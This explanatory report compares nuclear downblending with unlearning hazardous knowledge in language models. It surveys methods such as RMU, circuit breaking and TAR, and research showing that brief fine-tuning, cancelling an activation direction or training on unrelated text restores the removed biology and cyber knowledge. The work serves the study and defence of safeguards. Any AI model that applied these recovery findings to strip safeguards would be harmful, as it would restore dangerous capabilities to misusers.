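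By June the United States and Iran agreed on dilution in principle but not on what should happen to the uranium afterwards. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, insisted that dilution inside Iran was the only acceptable method, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says only acceptable way to handle enriched uranium is dilution* (2026). On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. For the enriched stock, it specified "the minimum methodology to be down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision, as quoted by Davenport (2026) in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. Trump still appeared to want the diluted uranium shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. The day after the signing, Vice President Vance announced that a final deal would destroy the stock, according to Iran International's *US says Iran deal will end enrichment, destroy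 uranium stocks, cap missiles* (2026). Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, criticised the memorandum for hiding disagreements behind imprecise language, as its wording on the uranium clearly did.

In an interview with Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*, the nuclear weapons specialist Andrea Stricker objected that Iran could reverse dilution, and called it "an unnecessary intermediary step" if the aim was to export or destroy the material. The Russian agreement partly answers this objection, because Russia also diluted its uranium before shipping it, so nobody had to guard weapons-grade material on its way across the Atlantic. But Russia had a buyer and a signed contract before it began. Iran has neither, so Stricker had good grounds to suspect that dilution would be the last step.

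It also matters whether Iran could enrich the diluted uranium again. Shortly before the 2025 strikes, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged its other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying it does not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Davenport reports that Trump had signalled he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment and that Iran wanted a shorter one. LEU kept in Iran would be a fairly small risk if the country had no working plant for 15 years, but it would give Iran a head start on enriching it further if a hidden plant were operating.

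The memorandum's 60-day deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August without one. In September, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that Iran had offered both to dilute the stock and to transfer it to a third party. If so, the offer no longer stood by November, when Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's security council, promised not to "remove a single atom", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Iran told the IAEA the same month that it would not discuss inspections under threat of attack.

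In early December António Guterres suggested a different exchange, in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would accept Iran's right to enrich uranium for civilian use (The Jerusalem Post, *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*). Araghchi said that "the path of diplomacy is not closed", but that the United States would first have to meet Iran's demands or take steps to build confidence (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

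Even if Iran firmly agreed to dilute its HEU, inspectors could not now confirm that it had diluted all of it. Instruments on the blending plant's pipes can show that the HEU Iran brings there has become LEU, but inspectors no longer have a reliable figure for Iran's total stock to compare it with. The United States could tolerate not knowing how much HEU Russia had kept, because everyone accepted that Russia would remain a nuclear power, whereas the purpose in Iran's case is to leave no HEU at all.

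### Why diluted plutonium is different

Russia complained about reversibility when it and the United States turned to plutonium, the other main material for nuclear weapons. In 2000 each country agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, and in 2010 they settled on using it as reactor fuel. The United States began building a fuel plant in South Carolina, but its cost rose so much that the Obama administration proposed abandoning it in 2016. The Energy Department would instead mix the plutonium with other materials and bury it about 650 metres down in a salt formation in New Mexico.

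President Putin objected that April that the United States could dig the plutonium up, purify it and use it in weapons again. He was right that it could be purified, because plutonium is a different element from anything the Energy Department would mix with it, and a chemical plant can separate them. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 makes it hard to recover only because the two are the same element.

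It is also impossible to dilute plutonium the way Russia diluted its uranium, by adding a harmless isotope of the same element, because no such isotope exists in useful amounts. Reactors produce plutonium in various isotopic mixtures, some harder to use in weapons than others, but the IAEA treats practically all of them as direct-use material, so plutonium has no counterpart to uranium's 20 percent enrichment line.

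Unlike mixing, a reactor splits part of the plutonium, shifts the rest away from the weapons-grade mixture of isotopes, and leaves it inside intensely radioactive spent fuel. In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed, as the standard for disposal, that weapons plutonium should become about as hard to recover as the much larger amount already in civilian spent fuel. Burial after mixing relies on depth, guards and the difficulty of digging unnoticed. These are real obstacles to a thief but much weaker ones to the government that owns the site, which was the government Russia was worried about.

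Still, the United States would have had little reason to dig up the plutonium. It had kept plenty for its weapons, just as Russia had kept HEU, and using that would have been far easier. Putin's motives were also mixed. When he suspended the agreement in October 2016, his conditions for resuming it included an end to American sanctions and a smaller NATO military presence in eastern Europe, neither of which concerned plutonium disposal. But the 2010 terms did require both countries to agree to any change of method, and the United States had announced its new plan without Russia's consent.

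The United States cancelled the fuel plant in 2018. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to halt most of the dilution programme and offer the surplus plutonium to companies as material for reactor fuel. Russia formally left the agreement that October.

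## What does unlearning change in a model, and how quickly is it undone?

Unlearning starts with a finished model that has the hazardous knowledge. The developer trains it a little further on text from the forget domain to make it worse at that subject, and usually on text from the retain domain to preserve its other abilities. This takes a tiny fraction of the work of pretraining, so it appeals to anyone who can't afford to train a model again. But the hazardous knowledge may still be in the model and easy to recover, which is the weakness Putin saw in the American plan for plutonium.

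### Gradient ascent

In ordinary training, a program gives the model some text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the next token badly. It then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes all those changes together, which completes one step. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent because each step moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

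Gradient ascent applies the same procedure to forget text with the sign reversed. Each step raises the loss, and the model gets worse at predicting sentences about, say, virology. The procedure has no natural stopping point, because a prediction can always get worse, and the same weights also handle grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model does. Researchers therefore usually combine it with ordinary training on retain text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the objective of this combination, known as gradient difference, as

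loss = −(loss on forget text) + *α* × (loss on retain text)

The developer chooses *α*. A larger value protects the retain domain better, and a value of zero leaves plain gradient ascent.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field by Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), concludes that gradient ascent takes a model along a new path instead of back along the one it took in training. The new path leaves the model's internal representations of the subject largely intact. One likely reason is that gradient ascent can raise the model's loss on a sentence without removing the fact in it. It only has to make other words more probable, which may take a much smaller change to the weights than removing the fact would.

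### Representation misdirection

Along with the WMDP test, Li and colleagues published representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that targets the model's internal processing instead of its predictions. A language model processes text in dozens of layers. For every token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations whenever the text belongs to the forget domain.

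The method needs two copies of the model: the original *M*, which stays frozen, and a copy *M*′, which training will change. Before training begins, the program picks a random direction **u**, a list of numbers with a total length of one, and keeps it fixed from then on. The developer picks a layer to work on. If *M*(*t*) and *M*′(*t*) stand for the activations that the two copies produce at that layer for a token *t*, the objective is

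forget loss = average over forget text of ‖*M*′(*t*) − *c***u**‖²

retain loss = average over retain text of ‖*M*′(*t*) − *M*(*t*)‖²

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The forget loss is small when every token of forget text produces nearly the same activations, *c* times **u**, whatever the token means. Because *c* is large, these activations are much bigger than usual, and experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that later layers process them poorly. The retain loss is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before. As in gradient difference, *α* sets the balance between forgetting and retaining.

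On Zephyr-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2 percent, leaving both not far above guessing. The MMLU score fell by only one point. Three older methods lowered the biology score to 43.8 percent at best and reduced the MMLU score by 7 to 17 points. Li and colleagues also tested the model on 122 biology questions they had left out of WMDP as too sensitive. Its accuracy on these fell about as much as on the public questions, so RMU's effect was not limited to the published test.

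The small loss on MMLU is an average over many subjects, so it obscures larger losses in some of them. The model's scores in college biology and college computer science changed little, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, even though MMLU's questions on those two subjects are introductory. RMU had removed, or at least blocked, much of what a student of virology or computer security would want from the model.

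### Circuit breaking

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) developed RMU into a family of methods with the somewhat different purpose of stopping a model from producing harmful answers of any kind, whether or not it still knows the facts behind them. The training data therefore consists of harmful answers, together with ordinary conversations and refusals that the model should handle as before.

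Their main method, representation rerouting, compares the activations that a harmful answer produces in the original model with those it produces in the model being trained. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes the similarity down to 0 and no further. Unlike RMU, the method sets no random target, so the new activations can point almost anywhere except in the direction that used to lead to a harmful answer. If the model starts on such an answer anyway, the text tends to break down, much as a circuit breaker cuts off a current. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. Its weight grows during training while the weight of the rerouting term shrinks.

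Zou and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The model's average rate of compliance with harmful requests, made plainly or through nine kinds of attack, fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent. Its score for ordinary conversation hardly changed. They argue that the protection should also work against future attacks, because every attack must produce the same harmful activations. This argument assumes that the weights stay as the developer left them. The attacks they tested manipulated either the prompt or the model's internal activity, and none fine-tuned the model.

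### Deleted or hidden?

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as neither exhibiting nor retaining the unwanted knowledge. Researchers have debated since 2024 whether unlearning removes any of the knowledge or only stops a model from exhibiting it.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU removed hazardous knowledge. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on Yi-34B, a larger model. The search got the original model to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps.

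Neither result is strong evidence of deletion. The jailbreak search used only one question from each of the two subjects. A probe can detect only what reaches the activations, and RMU scrambles these by design, so a probe would fail even if every fact were still in the weights. Li and colleagues acknowledged that because RMU had changed only three layers of the model, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

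Other researchers soon found signs that they were right to worry. According to Deeb and Roger, handwritten jailbreaks could still extract hazardous information from an RMU model, although many automated ones failed. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai argued that the method left much of the knowledge in place, and they recovered some of it by cancelling a single direction in the model's activations. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small replication on an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, got a similar result. The biology score rose from 28.0 to 53.9 percent without retraining, while the original model scored 73.2 percent.

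The same replication tested whether unlearning is just a form of refusal. It used a variant of RMU that refused 98 percent of harmful requests. Disabling the refusals brought that rate to zero, but the biology score did not recover. In this model at least, something other than the refusal mechanism was hiding the knowledge.

Sree Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning. A model may only stop giving the answers, its internal representations of the subject may weaken, or it may become equivalent to a model retrained without the text it was meant to forget. They call only the third "true forgetting", consider it the minimum defence needed for hazardous knowledge, and found no method that achieves it.

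That minimum may be stricter than necessary, since downblending doesn't remove uranium-235 either. If recovering hidden knowledge from a model took as much effort as enrichment, it would matter much less that the weights still held it. Finding out how much effort recovery takes is therefore at least as important as determining whether any knowledge was removed.

### Retraining on some facts to test for others

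Deeb and Roger begin with an exact definition of removal. Their example is a fact that nobody could guess, namely whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed this fact, the model's weights would be no different had the other year been correct. Let *Y* stand for the answer, *θ* for the original weights and *U*(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

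*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Somebody who studied the unlearned weights for as long as they liked would learn nothing about the year.

To estimate how close a method comes to this, they ran their retraining test on several sets of independent facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After Llama 3 8B unlearned a set, they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the other fifth, which contained 157 questions. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain domain by no more than 5 percent.

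Their main measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. Giving the original model the same retraining makes the comparison fair, because practice with the question format alone can raise a score. For facts the model learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method.

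The measure slightly overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 53. Guessing accounts for 25 points of each score, so the model would still have regained about 79 percent of the points it originally scored above guessing.

Retraining might rebuild the knowledge instead of uncovering it. Given a few facts about a subject it has lost, a model may be able to work out the rest from what it still knows. This is plausible for subjects whose facts are connected, but it is hard to see how a model could work out isolated dates this way.

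Deeb and Roger also checked their test on a case where they knew the answer. They taught a model the birth years of invented people by training only the first half of its layers. Then they made it unlearn some of these birth years by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on those birth years to 35 percent. Retraining on some of them quickly brought it back to 83 percent, so the test does detect hidden knowledge.

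Stronger unlearning did not help much either. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain domain to 25 percent, the model still recovered most of the removed years. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why RMU failed to delete the facts.

Deeb and Roger found one case in which most of the unlearned facts were not recovered. When they fine-tuned a model on invented birth years in the normal way and then applied gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, not much better than guessing. With RMU, it remained high. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which further training can reverse. But models learn most hazardous knowledge in pretraining. Several popular tests of unlearning use invented facts, so researchers who rely on them are likely to overestimate how well unlearning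 would work on real ones.

A high recovery rate is good evidence that a method hid the facts, but a low rate would not prove that it deleted them, because retraining on some facts might not reveal others hidden in different parts of the model. The test also works only for separate facts, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it would be hard to build one for a skill such as programming. This is a serious gap for safety, because Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless knowledge that unlearning rightly left in place. That could happen even if a method completely deleted a list of facts.

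### What recovery costs

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how little training it takes to undo unlearning. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP tests, then tested the resulting models with eleven attacks, five that worked through the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights. No fine-tuning attack took more than 16 steps or used more than 128 examples.

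The table gives their results for the three families of methods described above. The first four score columns are percentages, and the conversation score is out of 10.

| Model | Biology (WMDP) | Biology after the best prompt attack | Biology after the best attack on the model itself | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
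| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |

Circuit breaking did best of the eight methods by the usual standards. It lowered the biology score almost to the level of guessing, did little damage to other abilities, and was hard to get around with prompts. Yet brief fine-tuning recovered about nine-tenths of the points it had removed. Fine-tuning reversed just as much of the effect of gradient difference, which had also damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluent sentences. RMU was somewhat more resistant, with 16 steps of fine-tuning restoring about 70 percent of the lost points rather than all of them.

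For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step raised the model's biology score by more than 25 points. The one method that largely withstood fine-tuning was designed to do so, but the model it produced had a conversation score of only 1.2.

Some of the fine-tuning text came from the forget domain, so the models could have learned a little biology from it, but not enough to explain much of the recovery. WMDP has more than a thousand biology questions, and 128 passages could hardly teach a model the answers to most of them, let alone in one step. The more serious limitation is that all the models derive from a single model with 8 billion weights, and other models may behave differently.

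Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages of forget text to remove the biology knowledge, more than twelve times as many as anyone needed to restore it. At least by that measure, unlearning with these methods is harder than reversing it, whereas downblending uranium is easier than enriching it again. Anyone with the weights can reverse the unlearning using the same equipment as ordinary fine-tuning.

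The results are less damaging for a company that keeps its weights private. Li and colleagues excluded later fine-tuning from the threats they considered because such a company can apply unlearning just before it serves the model, even after a customer has fine-tuned it. They recognised that this does not help with a model people have already downloaded. The main threat to a closed model is prompting, which recovered only a few points from the circuit-breaking model.

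But a developer can't try every possible prompt, and fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what the untried ones might extract. Che and colleagues tested 65 models, counting several versions of each unlearning method, and fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute then ran its own attacks, which it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

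### Recovery without the forgotten material

If restoring a hazardous capability required hazardous text, anyone able to do it would already have much of what they wanted. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that the forgotten material may not be necessary. They took image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and used various methods to make them forget some of their training pictures. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50 percent. After further training on only the remaining pictures, accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100 percent.

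The control was a classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures. It also got about 50 percent of them right, presumably because they resembled others it had seen, but further training on the retained pictures did not improve its score on the forgotten ones. The retained pictures therefore could not have taught a classifier the forgotten ones, so the unlearned classifiers must have still had the information. Before the further training, the test had not distinguished the two kinds of classifier.

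Siddiqui and colleagues could predict which unlearned models would resist retraining, based on how far the weights had moved from their original values and whether all the models on a straight line between the old and new weights still worked well. If a method leaves the weights close to where they started, further training can easily reverse the change. This fits what Li and colleagues suspected about RMU, which alters only a few layers. Siddiqui and colleagues then used the finding to design more resistant methods.

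*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a similar result in a language model, even though forgetting virology is a much more complex task than forgetting a few pictures. Fine-tuning an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on material unrelated to biology raised its WMDP biology score from 28.1 to 69.5 percent, closing over nine-tenths of the gap to the original model's 73.2. Its MMLU score fell by about three points, so the model had not become better at tests in general. RMU's partial resistance in the experiments by Che and colleagues may therefore have been due to the particular attacks they chose.

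The biology score of a model unlearned by gradient difference also rose with training, from 26.4 to 54.1 percent, but its MMLU score rose even more, from 24.9 percent (the level of guessing) to 54.7. The method had apparently damaged the model so badly that any training would help it, so the low biology score had been weak evidence that the model had lost biology knowledge in particular.

The scores probably overstate how much useful knowledge returns. *Probing knowledge recovery* examined what the models wrote after a direction in their activations was cancelled, and found that only 40 to 47 percent of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. In the rest, the explanation was incoherent, contradicted the answer or was irrelevant. Some of this was damage from the unlearning itself, because even the answers these models had got right all along came with sound reasoning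 only about 60 percent of the time. The samples were small, and a more thorough attacker might repair the damage. Still, a model that picks the right option but explains it wrongly would be of limited use to someone trying to carry out a project.

If training on unrelated data is enough to reverse unlearning, far more people can do it than the few who have hazardous material to train on. Some may do it by accident. People routinely fine-tune open-weight models, and a business that adapted an unlearned model to its paperwork could restore the model's knowledge of virology without finding out. Re-enriching uranium is always deliberate, and inspectors who see enrichment can infer something about a state's intentions, whereas a developer who saw somebody fine-tuning a model on ordinary text would have no reason for suspicion.

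### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how RMU's durability changes with model size. They trained models from scratch, ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and used medicine as the harmless subject to be unlearned. After applying RMU, they fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted that kind of text as well as an ordinary model of the same size.

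Larger models needed less of this fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining. The same was true of models whose training data Rathi and Radford had filtered to remove medical text, but RMU's resistance to fine-tuning fell faster as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered models needed 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up, depending on the kind of filtering. The RMU model started out worse at predicting medical text than any of them, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models' losses fell gradually.

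A poor score immediately after unlearning is therefore a bad guide to how long the effect will last. Rathi and Radford's largest model was small, and they studied medicine instead of weapons, so their curve may not hold for the largest open-weight models. But developers usually test a method on small models first, and if the trend continues, those tests will make RMU look more durable than it would be in the larger models that matter most.

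## Can a model be trained to resist fine-tuning?

Developers who use ordinary unlearning optimise a model as released, but anyone who downloads it can train it further. Several research teams have tried to account for that later training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, as an attacker would, checks how much knowledge comes back, and adjusts the original so that less comes back next time. After many rounds, undoing the safeguard should take longer. Published estimates of how much longer range from a few dozen training steps to several thousand.

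### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR starts with a model that a simpler method has already unlearned. In each of 750 rounds, the program fine-tunes temporary copies for 64 steps and measures how well the safeguard survives in them. It then changes the original model's weights to reduce

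*λ*₁ × (average safeguard loss after a simulated attack) + *λ*₂ × (retain loss)

The developer chooses *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to balance resistance to fine-tuning against general ability. The safeguard loss is low only if the attacked copy still lacks the hazardous knowledge, so a model that is safe only before the attack has a high safeguard loss.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the copy 64 steps later would take an enormous amount of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, and adjusts the original as if repeating the attack would produce the same shift.

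The choice of safeguard loss matters too. An earlier method rewarded the model for raising the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then quickly fell again. TAR instead rewards the model when the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens. With this objective, the safeguard eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

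In the conference version of the same paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, usually 500 steps each. After these attacks, the TAR model's average score on WMDP's biology questions was 35.2 percent, compared with 64.9 percent for a model unlearned with RMU and 70.5 percent for the original. In chemistry and cybersecurity, its average stayed within four points of random guessing.

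But an attacker needs only one attack that works, so the average makes TAR look stronger than it is. Eighteen of the 26 biology attacks left the score at 30 percent or lower, but six raised it above 50, and the best reached 68, nearly the original model's score. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is sensitive to the kinds of attack used in training. They showed that a developer can patch particular weaknesses, but these have to be found before release, and an attacker can keep looking afterwards.

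TAR also lowered accuracy on the retain domain by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was less effective at preserving refusals than at preventing the recovery of hazardous knowledge. After fine-tuning, a TAR model complied with 63.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 percent for an ordinary refusal-trained model. Before fine-tuning, the TAR model's conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

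### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, up to 5,000 in their tests. In the conference version, they claimed hundreds. They also softened the abstract, which had called tamper resistance "a tractable problem", to say that progress on it is possible, but they kept the stronger wording in the body. Between the two versions, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others published a critical evaluation of how durable such safeguards are. Tamirisa and colleagues thank several of them for discussions in the conference version's acknowledgments.

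Outside tests support the lower figure at best. Casper and colleagues reviewed the field and found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but even the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when someone else attacks them. They add that methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. TAR fits this pattern, since it left a model barely able to converse in experiments by Che and colleagues. A ten-point loss on multiple-choice questions therefore greatly understates how much less useful TAR can make a model.

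Even thousands of steps might not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether finding suitable training text would take an attacker longer.

### Reusing simulated attacks

TAR simulates new attacks for every update to the model, which makes long simulated attacks very expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by a team based largely at Tsinghua University, introduces a method called PATCHER that simulates one longer attack and uses it many times. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps, then subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference, *δ*, is the attack vector. For the next 1,000 steps, the program trains the model to reduce

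*α* × (loss on safe answers with weights *θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*) × (loss on safe answers with weights *θ*)

where *θ* stands for the model's current weights. The first term trains the model to answer safely even after the attack has shifted its weights, and the second preserves its safe behaviour before any attack. The program then simulates a fresh attack and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all.

An attack vector gradually becomes inaccurate as the model it came from changes. The team's mathematical analysis suggests that this matters less than simulating too short an attack. The error from a short attack grows in proportion to the size of the training steps, while the error from reuse grows with the square of that size, which makes it smaller when the steps are tiny. This roughly matches the experiments, in which lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but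 reusing each vector for 500 steps instead of 200 made little difference. At 1,000 steps of reuse, the protection was noticeably weaker.

PATCHER protects a model's refusals and does not remove knowledge, so its results are only indirect evidence about capability removal. The main test used a small model with 1.5 billion weights. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful answers and maths problems, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2 percent of the harmful requests in one standard set. A model with ordinary safety training and no special defence complied with 56.0 percent. A TAR model did clearly worse, at 91.2 percent, though a rival team ran this test and used a much smaller model than the one TAR was designed for.

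The test attack used harmful answers from the same collection as PATCHER's simulated attacks. When the attack used a different collection, compliance was 71.4 percent, hardly better than the 76.1 percent for ordinary safety training. PATCHER therefore shares TAR's main weakness, which is that it protects best against attacks similar to those simulated in training.

Training took 2.25 hours, slightly less than the 2.5 hours for TAR but more than the one hour for ordinary safety training. Running the simulated attacks and the defence in parallel on separate processors cut the 2.25 hours to 1.55.

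### Moving the weights farther

Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned image classifiers resist retraining better when their weights end up far from the original ones, so they designed methods to increase that distance. One adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the damage by training on the images the model should not forget. Another includes the distance in the training objective, so that training increases it directly.

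Siddiqui and colleagues tested these methods on classifiers trained on 50,000 small pictures, 500 of which the classifier had to forget. They chose unusual pictures, because a classifier can often recognise a typical aeroplane even in a picture it wasn't trained on. They then retrained each classifier on the remaining pictures, sometimes adding up to 100 of the forgotten ones. Circuit breaking and several other methods lost nearly all their effect, while the two distance methods kept much more of theirs. They also applied TAR to classifiers that had already been through other unlearning methods, and it added no resistance.

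The most resistant methods also produced the classifiers with the lowest accuracy on new pictures. This is unsurprising because the weights that store the forgotten pictures also store everything else the classifier has learned. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a related method that repeatedly mixes a model's weights with random ones, like those of an untrained model. Too much mixing would erase everything the model has learned, so a developer has to balance forgetting against performance on the retain domain, the material the model is meant to keep.

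Moving the weights may work less well for language models. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that a large pretrained model is already close to good solutions for many tasks, which leaves little distance for a developer to add. They also note that earlier attempts to add distance by gradient ascent failed. An attacker also doesn't have to return to the original weights, because any weights that produce the hazardous answers will do, and some may be much nearer. The experiments on small classifiers can't show whether this is true of language models.

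### Removing knowledge along lesser-used directions

A developer can also choose more carefully which parts of the model's internal activity to change. A layer's activations for each token form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. As a model processes text on one subject, these points vary a lot along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along the many others, the minor components. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary unlearning mostly alters the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of the change in those components, but much less of the change in the minor ones.

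They explain this with an approximate formula:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c σ*² *T*)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the activations along a direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. Reversing the same share of the change takes a hundred times as many steps along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Nearly every example of text from the forget domain activates the dominant directions, so even a little of this text gives a consistent signal for restoring them.

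Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the forget loss, which concentrates the unlearning in the minor components. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's method of retraining a model on some facts and testing it on others. Retraining raised the biology accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU from 26.7 to 49.8 percent. With MCU added, accuracy rose from 28.0 to 48.7 percent, so MCU barely improved resistance to retraining.

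MCU worked better when combined with an older technique called CIR, which removes dominant components from the weight updates themselves. Without either technique, models trained with one unlearning method recovered to 58.8 percent in biology. With CIR alone they recovered to 29.7 percent, and with both techniques to 26.4 percent, close to guessing. In cybersecurity the scores were 55.8, 37.2 and 31.6 percent. CIR accounted for most of the reduction, although MCU clearly helped. The models with both techniques lost less than one point on MMLU, far less than models trained with TAR.

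By these figures, the combination balances resistance and general ability better than TAR does. But the figures come from the method's designers, and designers' figures for earlier defences have not held up well. The formula implies that relearning would eventually reverse the changes along minor components too. Xiao and colleagues argue that it would not, because the training signals along those directions differ from example to example and tend to cancel out. However, their analysis treats the model as approximately linear, and they leave formal guarantees as an open question.

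### Slowing learning down

Rosati and colleagues put many of these methods into a single framework by asking what determines the speed of fine-tuning. A simple case shows why curvature matters. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is (*L*/2)*w*², a valley with its bottom at zero. The number *L* measures the curvature, or how steeply the sides rise. The gradient is *Lw*, so a training step of size *η* changes the weight from *w* to

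(1 − *ηL*) *w*

If *η* is larger than 2/*L*, the weight jumps across the valley and lands farther from the bottom than it started. Each further step takes it farther away, and training breaks down. High curvature therefore requires small steps. In plain gradient descent, a real model's billions of weights all share one step size, so a single direction with high curvature slows progress in all the others.

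Even for the fastest possible method that uses only gradients, the standard bound on the number of steps is about

√(2*L d*² / *ε*)

where *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants and *ε* is the error the attacker will accept. A developer can try to increase *d*, as Siddiqui and colleagues do, or *L*. Because of the square root, making fine-tuning ten times slower takes a hundred times the curvature. Rosati and colleagues go much further and raise the curvature until the only safe steps are too small to have any effect.

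Their method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges part of the weights in a few layers and cancels the effect elsewhere in the model. The model's answers stay practically the same, but the curvature rises enormously. The change takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights, and scores on general tests moved by about a point at most. The main drawback is that SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is serious because many people download open-weight models to adapt them. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions can block training only on chosen subjects.

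### The defences compared

Rosati and colleagues also compared SpecDef with ten existing defences, nearly all applied to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each version on biology text with up to five step sizes, stopping when its WMDP score passed 60 percent, when the model collapsed or after 510 steps. The table shows the methods this report has described, with scores in percent and averages over three runs.

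| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Final score with the smallest steps | Fewest steps to pass 60 percent, at any step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 61 | 10 |
| Circuit breaking | 25 | 60 | 23 |
| RMU | 26 | 56 | 23 |
| Gradient difference | 23 | 44 | 50 |
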